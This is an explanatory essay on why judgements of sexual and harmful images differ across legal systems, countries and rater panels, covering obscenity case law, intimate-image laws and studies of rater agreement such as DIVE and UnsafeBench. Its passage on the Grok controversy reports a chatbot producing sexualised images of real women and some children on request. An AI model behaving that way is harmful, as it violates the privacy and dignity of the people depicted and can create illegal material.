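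Until 2019, prosecutors worked from a list that included some acts adults could legally perform but not depict, according to the BBC's *Obscene porn rules relaxed in England and Wales*. Under the current guidance, they are unlikely to charge anyone if the activity is consensual, causes no serious harm and has no close link to other crimes, and if the likely audience is neither under 18 nor otherwise vulnerable. The couple's photograph would probably be safe from prosecution on a website that checks ages, but the same picture might not be on a site popular with schoolchildren.

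In its revised guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service (2019) said that prosecutors must apply the statutory test and "not personal morality or taste". The revision helps by replacing much of the argument about corruption with questions about crime and consent, but prosecutors still have to judge harm by "contemporary social standards". The Service also concedes that consent may be hard to determine from the material itself, since a gag or ropes, for instance, do not prove that someone was unwilling.

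Canadian courts went further in making harm the test. They had previously used a national community standard, which concerned what Canadians would not tolerate *other* Canadians seeing rather than what they would choose to see themselves. A rater who dislikes pornography but thinks others should be free to watch it would answer those two questions differently.

In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada tied tolerance to harm. Donald Butler's shop in Winnipeg sold and rented hard-core videos, and prosecutors brought 250 charges. Robertson (1992) reports in *Obscenity*, a research paper for the Canadian parliament, that the trial judge convicted him on eight counts, concerning eight films, and acquitted him on the rest. The appeal judges then voted three to two to convict on every count, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

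Justice Sopinka's opinion for the Court divided pornography into three groups. Explicit sex with violence is almost always obscene. Explicit sex that is degrading or dehumanizing may be obscene if the risk of harm is substantial. Other explicit sex is "generally tolerated in our society" and is not obscene unless its makers used children. The couple's photograph belongs in the last group. Justice Gonthier was less sure that this group was always lawful, because the way a picture presents its subject might cause harm even if the acts it shows are unobjectionable.

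"Degrading" is still an evaluative label, and the evidence of harm was weak. Sopinka accepted that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to establish, but held that Parliament could act on a "reasoned apprehension of harm". Crerar, writing in the *Ottawa Law Review*, argued that the test depended in practice on judges' intuitions about an abstract community and had led lower courts to decide cases inconsistently. Taylor, in *Gay and Lesbian Pornography and the Obscenity Laws in Canada*, objected that officials had used the test disproportionately against gay and lesbian material. In 2000 the Supreme Court accepted that customs officers had treated a gay and lesbian bookshop unfairly, but blamed the officers rather than the test.

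In *R. v. Labaye* (2005), a case about a swingers' club in Montreal, the same court stopped using community tolerance as the test. The majority asked who "the community" was in a diverse society, and concluded that witnesses, judges and jurors had tended to apply their personal views under the old test. Prosecutors now have to prove harm, or a significant risk of it, serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. Lower courts had convicted the club's owner, partly because they thought Canadians would not tolerate group sex. The Supreme Court acquitted him because everyone present had consented and the door was locked.

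*Labaye* concerned conduct, but its test also governs obscenity. In *Reconstitutions of Harm*, Jochelson and Gacek (2019) examined 48 later cases that used the test and found that judges often accepted inference or the "obviousness" of a harm where the *Labaye* majority had wanted evidence. They conclude that the decisions may still reflect judges' tastes. If so, replacing "offensive" with "harmful" in the instructions to raters may change their labels less than a developer hopes.

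### Context in India, genitals in Japan

India's courts kept the Hicklin test long after Britain had replaced it. In 2014, two judges of the Supreme Court of India rejected it in favour of contemporary community standards in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal*. The case was about a nude photograph of the tennis player Boris Becker and his fiancée, the actress Barbara Feltus, with his arm covering her breasts. A sports magazine and a newspaper in Kolkata had reprinted it from a German magazine in 1993, and a local lawyer complained that it would corrupt the young.

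The judges held that nudity is not obscene in itself and that courts should judge obscenity by the standards of the average person, applied nationally. They gave weight to the article's message against racism and its account of Becker's defense of interracial relationships, and to the fact that Feltus's father had taken the photograph. A rater who saw only the photograph could not have known what the article said or who had taken the picture.

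This test would probably not protect the imaginary couple's photograph. The judgment covers sexual material that tends to excite "lustful thoughts", which is the usual purpose of pornography. India's Information Technology Act also makes it a crime to publish depictions of sexually explicit acts electronically, without requiring proof that they offend community standards. Datta (2014), in *India's Supreme Court junks the Hicklin Test*, saw little reason to celebrate the new standard. A year before the judgment, HarperCollins India pixellated nine panels of a graphic novel as a precaution but left the author's account of his encounters with sex workers unchanged.

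In Japan, masking of that kind is normal commercial practice. Article 175 of the Penal Code punishes the distribution of obscene material with up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 2.5 million yen, or both, but does not define "obscene". Japanese courts define it as material that needlessly stimulates sexual desire, harms ordinary people's sense of shame and offends good sexual morals. Every part of that definition is evaluative. But people conventionally take the ban to mean images of genitalia, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on the internet and human rights, so publishers blur the genitals before selling such images. The couple's photograph would be obscene as taken, but publishers could generally sell it with the genitals pixelated.

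Raters could apply this convention consistently, but it is unclear what harm it prevents, because the blurred version shows the same people doing the same thing.

Even this rule has exceptions. *2003 (Gyo-Tsu) 157*, a 2008 judgment of the Supreme Court of Japan, concerned a 384-page book of work by the American photographer Robert Mapplethorpe. Customs officers had stopped its Japanese publisher from importing a copy in 1999, though the book was already on sale in Japan. Twenty of the photographs showed male genitals prominently. The majority held that the book was not obscene, citing Mapplethorpe's reputation, the small share of pages involved, the use of black and white, and the absence of intercourse. In February 1999 the same court had ruled against an exhibition catalogue containing five of the same photographs. The majority said the two decisions did not conflict because the books differed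 in composition and the dates were different.

The publisher won the case but received no damages, because the judges thought the earlier ruling had given customs officials reasonable grounds for their mistake. In image labelling, this would be like a rater choosing the wrong label without being careless. Justice Horigome dissented. He thought that the artist's standing should make no difference, and that criminal courts had settled that a photograph is obscene if it shows genitals plainly, on a large scale and at the centre.

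Japanese judges have been less willing to consider context outside the work. In the Supreme Court of Japan's *2017 (A) 829*, decided in 2020, an artist had sent supporters a three-dimensional scan of her own genitals, partly so that they could make something with it. The court held that obscenity depended only on the visible form of the data, and it refused to weigh the artistic value of letting people take part. An Indian court following *Aveek Sarkar* would have paid more attention to what she was trying to communicate.

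The two countries also differ on which year's standards to apply. The Indian judges applied the mores of 2014 to a photograph printed in 1993, while the Japanese judges, ruling in 2008, applied the standards of 1999, the year customs officials had acted.

Article 175 does not require a real victim. Free Malaysia Today's *Japan arrests four for obscene AI images* (2025) reported that Tokyo police arrested four people in April 2025 on suspicion of selling posters of imaginary naked women made with AI software. According to South China Morning Post's *4 arrested in Japan over sales of AI-generated porn*, the sellers displayed censored pictures in online auctions and delivered uncensored ones. These were arrests, not convictions, but they show that police were willing to act even though the women did not exist. In Canada, a similar poster would usually be lawful.

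*Lady Chatterley's Lover* allows a rough comparison of all four countries. The Supreme Court of Japan held the Japanese translation obscene in 1957 (CBLDF, *Codifying Obscenity in Japan*, 2012). English jurors cleared the book in 1960 and Canadian judges in 1962, but in *Ranjit D. Udeshi v. State of Maharashtra* (1964) the Supreme Court of India upheld a bookseller's conviction for selling it. The courts used different tests, so their even split does not show how far public opinion differed.

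### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights has declined to impose a common standard on its member states. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary to protect morals, among other things. The court gives each state some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, to decide what is necessary, and then reviews whether the national authorities stayed within it.

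In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the publisher Richard Handyside challenged his conviction over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a section on sex. English magistrates had fined him and ordered the seized copies destroyed, though the book circulated freely in much of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against him by 13 votes to 1. It found no "uniform European conception of morals" in the laws of the member states, and reasoned that national authorities were better placed to judge because they were in continuous contact with their own societies. The judgment also protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", so national authorities' discretion has limits.

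*Müller v. Switzerland* (1988) applied the same reasoning to pictures. Josef Felix Müller had painted three large canvases of sexual acts, some involving animals, for an exhibition in Fribourg that was free and open to all ages. A man complained after his young daughter reacted badly to them. Swiss courts fined Müller and the organisers and confiscated the paintings. Müller argued that he had shown similar work elsewhere without trouble. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that views of sexual morality differ even within one country, and upheld the fines.

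Under this doctrine, two countries can give the same picture opposite labels without either violating the Convention. This gives a developer very little help in choosing a label, because the Strasbourg court was deciding how much disagreement international law should permit, not which local view was right.

| Test | What the court decides | The couple's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Hicklin (1868) | Could it corrupt a suggestible person who might find it? | Almost certainly obscene |
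| England and Wales, current guidance | Would it corrupt the people likely to see it? | Prosecution unlikely if the likely audience is adult |
| Canada since 2005 | Does it cause or seriously risk harm to people or society? | Generally lawful |
| India since 2014 | Would it excite lust, by the average person's national standard? | Probably obscene, and separately illegal online |
| Japan | Does it offend sexual morals? In practice, are genitals visible? | Obscene uncensored, generally saleable if masked |
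| European Court of Human Rights | Did the state stay within its margin? | Different national answers may stand |

A developer that offers the same model in every country cannot avoid these differences by choosing where to keep its servers. English courts, for example, can try a person who uploads obscene material abroad if someone downloads it in England.

### Sexual images of children

Countries agree far more about sexual images of children. More than 170 states have joined a 2000 United Nations protocol that requires them to criminalise producing and distributing such material. The prohibition applies whether or not local people find a particular image offensive.

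Laws on sexual images of children differ in marginal cases, such as images made without a real child. The law in England and Wales treats everyone under 18 as a child for this purpose, although the age of consent to sex is 16. It also has a separate offence of possessing certain non-photographic images, which can include drawings. Japan's child pornography law protects real children and does not cover purely fictional characters in comics. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images made without any real child. Federal prosecutors can still charge wholly synthetic material as obscene, but a jury must then apply community standards.

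Images altered from photographs of a real child are easier to classify because they have an identifiable victim. In August 2026, Japanese police arrested a man on suspicion of using AI to turn pictures of a 12-year-old girl into nude images, which he allegedly shared in an online group open to over 1,000 people, according to Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images*. The software may have been much like that used for the posters of imaginary women.

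People who agree that a category of imagery should be illegal may still disagree about what belongs in it. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2019), Kloess and colleagues studied how four employees of a British police force and one experienced researcher classified between 1,212 and 2,233 images according to whether each was indecent and whether it depicted a child. The researchers found considerable agreement but also considerable disagreement, and then held group discussions about how the raters had reached their decisions.

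Five people cannot represent all police analysts, but these five were working with a legal definition and had far more relevant experience than an ordinary rater. Nobody in the study was defending a different moral view of the crime. This kind of disagreement arises because the definition is hard to apply, especially when age is uncertain. Most developers could not repeat the study with their own models, because making such images for raters to label would itself be a crime in many countries.

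### Intimate images without consent

Many countries have also begun to punish people who share sexual pictures of someone, including fakes, without that person's consent. American prosecutors had been using obscenity law against some of this conduct, as Kinsley's collection of cases shows, but the newer laws address the lack of consent directly.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers computer-made forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic pictures. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that publication caused harm or was intended to, and that the subject had not voluntarily exposed, in public or commercially, what the image shows. Since May 2026, online platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images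 within 48 hours of a valid request.

England and Wales introduced a broader sharing offence in January 2024. It applies to pictures that show, or appear to show, a person in an intimate state, if the person did not consent and the sharer did not reasonably believe they had. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create it, even if nobody shares it.

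A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing intimate or sexually manipulated images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to put it into national law. The directive does not require them to criminalise creating a fake and keeping it private, so the EU minimum is still narrower than English law.

These laws also differ in what they count as intimate. The American definition requires sexual conduct, bodily fluids or uncovered parts of the body such as genitals or a woman's nipple. The English definition treats breasts, buttocks and genitals as exposed even when only underwear covers them. A fake picture of a colleague in lingerie could therefore be a crime in England but fall outside the American federal law.

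That difference mattered in the controversy over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is available on the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often produced pictures of women, and some of children, in bikinis or underwear. Governments responded differently. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove obscene content and report on its safeguards within 72 hours. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation under online safety law, while ministers hurried to bring the new offence of creating intimate images into force. The European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks.

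Governments responded on different legal grounds, but none argued that undressing strangers in images should be acceptable wherever local taste allowed it. X announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever doing so was illegal. The same model would therefore follow different rules depending on where the user was.

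The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Its researchers classified the images without the prompts, so they could count people in underwear but could not tell how many of the images were photographs of real people that had been altered without their consent.

### Facts outside the picture

Raters who label images for a developer have the same difficulty. The couple in the photograph might be professional performers who sell it. But one of them might instead have posted it after a breakup, someone might have pasted a neighbour's face onto the woman, or the man might have been 17. The photograph could look the same in all four cases, and two careful raters would give it the same label each time. Their labels would be reliable but would not distinguish a lawful business from several serious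 crimes.

A developer sometimes has better evidence about an AI-generated image than a rater does. A name in the prompt or an uploaded photograph may show that the person depicted is real, but usually not whether they consented. An invented person has no age to check, so the test in English law depends partly on whether a realistic computer-made image gives viewers the impression that it shows a child.

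A model cannot learn to distinguish consensual images from non-consensual ones that look the same if its labels are based only on the finished pictures. The developer can have raters reject all realistic explicit images of adults, including those that nobody would object to, or accept them and fail to exclude the non-consensual ones. The developer needs a record of who is shown, how old they are and what they agreed to in order to draw the line where these laws do.

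## How far do people agree when they rate the same images?

Courts in different countries reach different verdicts partly because they ask different questions. Researchers can remove that source of disagreement by asking many people the same question about the same images. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images from 637 people in a dataset named DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation). The raters disagreed a great deal, with an inter-rater reliability of only 0.24.

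That seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' remark that judgments of image safety vary little. But the researchers had deliberately chosen images that earlier raters had disputed, and those raters had agreed much more on the larger collection the images came from. Measured agreement depends heavily on which images people see and on who rates them.

### What the DIVE raters did

The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for innocent-sounding prompts that made text-to-image models produce unsafe pictures. The researchers chose 300 "explicit" pictures, 250 "violent" ones and 450 that showed "bias", meaning stereotypes or hate. The prompts in the "explicit" category include "woman in maid outfit" and "lesbians at the club", so some of those pictures were probably suggestive without showing nudity or sex.

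The raters lived in the United States or Britain and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, which they formed by combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 pictures, so each picture received about 32 ratings, from at least 20 of the 30 groups. (The study gives the total number of ratings as both 31,980 and 35,164. The difference is almost exactly five per rater, which is how many harmless pictures each person saw as a check on attention.)

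Raters saw the prompt first and could skip the picture. If they looked at it, they scored how harmful or offensive they found it, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("completely"), and then how they thought other people would find it. They could also answer "unsure". Because raters always saw the prompt, their scores may reflect the words as well as the picture, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two.

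A reliability of 0.24 matters much more for a small panel than for a large one. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of two such raters would give a reliability of roughly 0.39, rising to 0.61 with five raters and 0.90 with thirty. A second group of thirty people, recruited in the same way, would therefore rank these pictures much as the first group did, while two people would often produce labels that contradict those of another two.

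### Small differences between groups

Women gave higher harm scores than men, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters. The researchers measured each difference as the chance that a randomly chosen score from one group is higher than one from the other, so 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Average score, harm to self | Chance the first is higher, harm to self | Chance the first is higher, harm to others |
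|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, even the one for age, because with nearly 32,000 ratings even a trivial difference can be significant. The percentages may somewhat understate the gaps between groups, because the researchers compared scores for pictures on the same topic, not for the same picture, and differences between pictures add noise to the comparison.

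Most of the disagreement in DIVE was between people in the same demographic group, so a developer would hardly have got more consistent labels by hiring raters who resembled one another. Reliability was 0.24 among men, 0.25 among women, and between 0.23 and 0.27 within each ethnic group and each age band. Combining age with ethnicity gave a wider range, from 0.19 among East Asian raters aged 44 or over to 0.33 among Black raters aged 18 to 27.

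Rastogi and colleagues put more weight on the ratio of a group's internal agreement to its agreement with everyone else. For young Black raters this ratio was 1.38, and the result held up after a correction for testing many groups. These raters did share some views that outsiders did not, but agreement was low both within the group (0.33) and with everyone else (0.24). A panel made up entirely of young Black raters would still have disagreed about most of what other panels disagreed about.

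The researchers also simulated small panels. For each picture, they drew five scores at random from one group, such as women, and five from everyone else. They averaged each panel's scores and labeled the picture unsafe for that panel if the average exceeded a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and counted the pictures that one panel labeled unsafe and the other labeled safe in at least half of the repetitions.

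Panels of women flagged most of the pictures that panels of men flagged, plus 9 to 14 in each category that the men passed. Ethnic differences were largest for bias. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 pictures for bias that panels of other raters passed, or about 6% of the 450. White panels passed 17 that non-White panels flagged. Age made little difference for explicit or violent pictures.

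These counts are less certain for ethnicity than for gender. Each picture had only about six raters from any one ethnic group, so drawing five of them 100 times mostly reuses the same people, and another six might have objected to different pictures. The counts also include only disagreements that recur from panel to panel. A picture that one panel of five women flags and the next passes tends to be left out. There must be many such pictures if the average of five raters has a reliability of only about 0.61.

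### Policy raters and automatic filters

Policy raters have learned a written safety policy, so they might do better. Five of them had already judged each picture for Adversarial Nibbler. Rastogi and colleagues compared their majority judgment with the results of two automatic filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters judged 24% of the pictures unsafe, while ShieldGemma classified 25% as unsafe and LlavaGuard 34%.

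Although their totals were similar, the three often disagreed about individual pictures. All three called the same picture unsafe only 88 times. Independent verdicts at those rates would have coincided about 20 times, so the three agreed more often than chance would predict, but Fleiss' kappa was only about 0.33.

| Category | All three say safe | All three say unsafe | Split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
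| Explicit | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) | 134 (45%) | 300 |
| Violent | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) | 142 (57%) | 250 |
| Bias | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) | 127 (28%) | 450 |

More than half of the 88 pictures are in the explicit category. The DIVE raters, policy raters and filters agreed most often about bias, but almost all of that agreement was on pictures that all three passed. The DIVE raters objected to many of the bias pictures that the other two had passed, and Rastogi and colleagues suggest that existing safety checks miss some biased images.

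Another explanation is that the two kinds of human rater had different tasks. A policy may tolerate mild stereotypes on purpose, so policy raters who let them pass may be applying it correctly. The DIVE raters had no such policy. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their instructions, which describe the task as highly subjective and ask raters to draw on "your unique values and your personal experiences". Raters who follow that instruction will disagree with people who have other values. The researchers also used the higher of each rater's two scores for this comparison, which makes the DIVE raters look stricter than their own reactions would. They had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from training and how much from background.

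### The effect of choosing disputed images

To find pictures that divide people for DIVE, the researchers counted six opinions on each one, from the five policy raters and the person who submitted it as unsafe. They took the pictures on which opinion was evenly split first, then those with increasingly lopsided splits, until they had 50 for most combinations of category and topic. An earlier report on the same data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), gives the policy raters' votes before and after this selection.

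| "Unsafe" votes from five policy raters | Source pool | Share of pool | DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,768 | 34% | 366 |
| 1 | 447 | 9% | 228 |
| 2 | 219 | 4% | 165 |
| 3 | 196 | 4% | 134 |
| 4 | 281 | 5% | 52 |
| 5 | 2,308 | 44% | 55 |
| Total | 5,219 | 100% | 1,000 |

In the source pool, all five policy raters were on the same side for 4,076 of 5,219 pictures, or 78%. In DIVE this was true of only 42%. The selection removed nearly all the pictures that everyone had called unsafe. (The 78% may be slightly too high, because policy raters could also answer "unsure", and a picture with no "unsafe" votes may have received some of those.)

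These votes are enough to calculate agreement for both sets, if "unsure" counts as not unsafe. Two policy raters picked at random would agree on about 90% of the source pool, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.79. They would agree on about 71% of the pictures in DIVE, where kappa is about 0.29. The raters, the policy and the votes are the same in both calculations, so the drop comes from the choice of pictures. Most researchers would call a kappa of 0.79 substantial agreement, and 0.29 is not much better than the 0.24 of untrained raters.

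The 0.29 somewhat understates agreement among policy raters, because the researchers used these same votes to choose the pictures, and some of the split votes must have been slips that nobody would repeat. A new set of policy raters would probably agree a little better on the same 1,000 pictures. The 0.24 comes from new raters, so it avoids this problem, but it still describes agreement only on pictures that an earlier panel found difficult.

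The source pool isn't typical either, because it contains only pictures from people who set out to provoke an unsafe image and thought they had succeeded. In 1,768 cases, none of the five policy raters agreed with that person. People who enter a challenge have a reason to call their own finds unsafe, so these cases may exaggerate how often people sincerely disagree. Most of what ordinary users generate is presumably more innocuous, and raters would agree on a larger percentage of it, although kappa could still be low for the reasons explained earlier.

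### Nudity, violence and hate

Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2024 that untrained raters and policy raters disagreed with each other more about bias than about sexual or violent pictures. Agreement within each group may have followed a different pattern.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct figures. Members of the research team labelled generated images as showing no or weak violation, a borderline case or an explicit violation. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, 0.38 for self-harm, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Each of the last four figures comes from only about 90 to 130 images, so the differences between self-harm, violence and suicide mean little, but the gap between nudity and hate is large enough to take seriously.

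The difference also makes sense, because raters can look for a nipple or genitals, but to call a picture hateful they have to decide which group it refers to and whether it mocks that group. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in comments by the DIVE raters, many of whom seemed to find nudity simple to flag and treated stereotyping as a matter of degree.

Even 0.57 is modest agreement for colleagues on the same project. The three-point scale may be part of the reason, since Fleiss' kappa counts ratings one point apart as complete disagreements.

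In *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers labelled 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or "not applicable", using definitions of 11 unsafe categories from an OpenAI content policy. Two of them labelled every image independently, the third labelled only the images on which they disagreed, and the majority decided the final label. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.47 overall, and only slightly higher for images from the web (0.49) than for AI-generated ones (0.46).

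Some of that disagreement was about whether a picture was legible rather than whether it was harmful. The "not applicable" label was meant mainly for pictures too blurred or garbled to judge, and 2,786 images ended up with it. The finished dataset shows one label per image, so people who download it may not realise how often two raters with the same definitions chose different labels.

Qu and colleagues rated the images themselves for a good reason, to avoid exposing other people to harmful pictures. Many research teams face the same problem, which helps explain why small panels of colleagues are so common. But these raters share a workplace and a profession, and often a view of what the project should find. The level of agreement also varies from panel to panel. The two experienced raters in the study by Leng and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.786 on a safe-or-unsafe question, far above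 0.47. Differences in the images, the answer options or the raters could each explain the gap.

### Why raters objected

Wang and colleagues read the 5,372 comments that the DIVE raters left. The comments show that some raters reached the same verdict for different reasons, while others disagreed despite starting from the same facts.

The prompt "A secretary sitting on the table" produced a picture that 19 people marked as sexual and 18 as a stereotype; some evidently chose both. Only four marked it as not harmful. If the developer had asked only whether the picture was safe, the raters would have seemed nearly unanimous. A model trained on that label could learn to avoid short skirts, women in offices, or both.

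Another picture showed a sleeping man covered in red paint, as the prompt had requested. Twenty-eight people marked it as violent and four as not harmful. Some raters thought the paint was blood. Others knew from the prompt that it was paint but expected viewers without the prompt to be frightened. Many developers show raters only the image, so their raters would not be told that the red was paint and could label the picture differently.

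Some raters judged the prompt, although the instructions asked about the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." People who had just read an offensive request found it hard to set aside. Poor image quality also affected their ratings. Several raters described distorted faces as disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain, but another called a distorted face harmless. As image models improve, fewer images will have this defect, and labels collected on older models' images may become misleading even if nobody's values have changed.

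The comments represent the raters unevenly, since a third left none and 90 people left more than 20 each. Wang and colleagues used a language model to detect moral concerns in the comments, and found slightly less agreement on pictures whose comments expressed care for others or "purity", a concern linked to disgust. But in a test on other text, the model had detected only 20% of the passages that expressed purity, so this result is weak.

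### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Raters also disagree because they have different viewers in mind. About 79% of the DIVE raters gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and 11% did the reverse. If raters aren't told whose reaction matters, each of them has to choose. Similarly, American jurors' obscenity verdicts can depend on whom they imagine as the average person.

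Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that raters agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves. The average was 0.658 for harm to others and 0.568 for harm to self, on a measure where higher values mean more agreement. Wang and colleagues write the opposite, but their figures are easier than their statement to reconcile with DIVE, in which men differed less from women, and Black raters less from White raters, when they judged on behalf of others. People with different reactions may still have similar ideas about what offends the public.

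If so, a developer could raise agreement by asking raters how other people would react, but the labels would then record guesses, which could be wrong and which also vary. Raters were not told who the "others" were. White raters placed other people's reactions 0.34 points above their own, while the gap for Black raters was 0.14 points.

Women gave higher scores than men in DIVE, and this difference does not seem to be specific to sexual imagery, although many of the sexual pictures showed women. Wang and colleagues tested a related difference, which was that the gap between harm to self and harm to others was smaller for women than for men. When they left out the 350 sexual and gender-related pictures, the gap was still smaller for women, by nearly the same amount.

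Belonging to a group does not always make people stricter about harm to that group. One picture was generated from a prompt containing a racist slur against Black people. Every Black rater called it safe, but a panel without them would have unanimously called it unsafe, as all the other raters did. This is only one picture, and only a handful of its raters were Black.

### Choosing raters who agree

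Researchers often require raters to pass a test before they start. These tests remove people who are careless or have misunderstood the rules, but they can also remove people who understand the rules and disagree with the examples.

Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants consider a topless sunbather safe and 30 do not. The test has 20 pictures and a pass mark of 80%. Six of the pictures show topless sunbathers, which the answer key calls safe. The 30 strict applicants get all six wrong, score 70% and fail, while the other 70 pass. The researchers can then report perfect agreement about topless sunbathers, although 30% of the applicants disagreed.

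Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a test with that pass mark in *VMODA*. They had built an automatic moderation system and wanted people to check the labels in two published collections of memes. Eighty raters with expertise in security and content safety took part. The test used examples on which the system and the original labels agreed, so anyone who often disagreed with both could not qualify.

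Those who passed then reviewed memes whose original label conflicted with the output of at least three of the system's four versions. They overturned 525 of 683 labels in one collection and 356 of 489 in the other, roughly three in four each time. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence of mislabelling and of close alignment between their system and human judgment.

They may be right about many of the labels, and the maintainers of two datasets have confirmed some corrections. But the raters had qualified partly by agreeing with the system's labels, so they were not neutral. The three-in-four rate also applies only to memes where the system's label differed from the dataset's. Raters overturned the labels of about 15% of all the memes tested in one collection and 18% in the other, and nobody reviewed the memes where the two labels matched.

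DIVE's recruitment was also selective, although the researchers worked hard to include different people. They invited only people who had agreed to see harmful content, which probably excluded some of those whom it upsets most. They also flagged for manual review anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, because someone clicking through without looking might do that, but a tolerant person might too. The reviewers considered time spent and comments before discarding anyone, so they may well have kept the tolerant raters. Still, both steps tend to remove people with extreme views, so the public could disagree about these pictures even more than the DIVE raters did.

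### Clear cases and disputed ones

People agree most about images that are plainly innocuous and images that openly show sex or nudity. The DIVE researchers used an image of the first kind, a photograph of an Irish dog, to check attention. For the second kind, Bao and colleagues ran one version of their system on 8,595 images from a pornography dataset, and it classified only 82 of the images labelled pornographic as normal. Three of the researchers reviewed those 82 and thought that 62 were normal or at least not pornographic. Many of the labelling errors arose because the dataset's makers had taken still frames from pornographic videos, and some frames showed nothing explicit. By contrast, the system disputed about a fifth of the meme labels, even though three versions had to agree before a meme label counted as disputed.

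Raters agree much less about images they have to interpret, such as those showing a suggestive pose, a stereotype or a red stain that could be blood. Hate and bias seem to be the hardest categories to agree on. It is less clear where violence ranks, because raters may see the same injury but disagree about whether it is too graphic.

The public may disagree about an image even when policy raters agree. In the 2024 report by Rastogi and colleagues, untrained raters gave a wide range of scores even to pictures on which all five policy raters agreed. When the policy raters had all said "unsafe", young Black women mostly agreed with them, while young East Asian men gave lower scores. Each of these groups had only about one rater per picture, so the difference may partly reflect the views of a few individuals.

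The remark by Yang and colleagues could therefore be accurate for the pictures their two raters saw. In a batch like the Adversarial Nibbler pool, two policy raters would disagree on one picture in ten, which a developer might fairly call minor. In a batch like DIVE, they would disagree on nearly three in ten.

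## Does the judgement change with country, culture and community?

DIVE's raters all lived in the United States or Britain, so their disagreements give little idea of how people in other countries would judge the same pictures. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful post, from terrorism to clickbait. The survey took place before text-to-image models were in wide use.

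Each person read short descriptions of 33 of the 66 kinds of post, chosen at random and translated into their country's main language. For each one, they named a fine for the person who posted it and an amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers rescaled the answers to account for people's different ideas of a large sum, averaged the two amounts, and ranked the 66 kinds within each country. The table gives the median rank for each of four groups of posts, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

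| Country | Vulnerable groups, such as children | Sexual content | Violence | Platform abuse and spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 18.5 | 21.5 | 43 | 61.5 |
| India | 13 | 30.5 | 43 | 57.5 |
| Philippines | 9 | 32 | 46 | 57.5 |
| United States | 5.5 | 32 | 23 | 59.5 |
| Indonesia | 16 | 37.5 | 42 | 56.5 |
| Turkey | 9 | 37.5 | 41 | 61.5 |
| Brazil | 9 | 39.5 | 27 | 59.5 |
| Vietnam | 18 | 43.5 | 40 | 56.5 |

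People in all eight countries ranked harm to vulnerable groups near the top and spam at the bottom. They agreed less about what lay between, including most sexual content. Egyptians ranked sexual content far above violence, while Americans and Brazilians ranked violence higher. Adult sexual activity was 43 places higher in one country than in another. Countries agreed about child exploitation, but their rankings of "minor sexualization" differed by up to 45 places, which tied for the largest gap in the survey.

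Even the least similar countries in the study by Jiang and colleagues had a good deal in common. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, Egypt and Vietnam, the least similar pair, scored 0.63, and India and the Philippines scored 0.89. Jiang and colleagues conclude that countries disagreed much more than they agreed, but these correlations suggest milder disagreement.

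A rank also compares a post only with other posts. Egyptians ranked sexual posts as worse than most of the others, but this doesn't show that they objected to them more strongly than Vietnamese people did. Participants also saw no pictures, so one person may have imagined a film still and another hard-core pornography. Some of the difference between countries could come from what people imagined.

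### The same film in different countries

Film classification avoids that problem, because boards in different countries judge the same film. French cinemas could admit 12-year-olds to *Fifty Shades of Grey* (2015), a drama about a sadomasochistic relationship. The British board restricted it to adults. In the United States it was rated R, which admits children under 17 with an adult, and Malaysia's censors banned it from cinemas.

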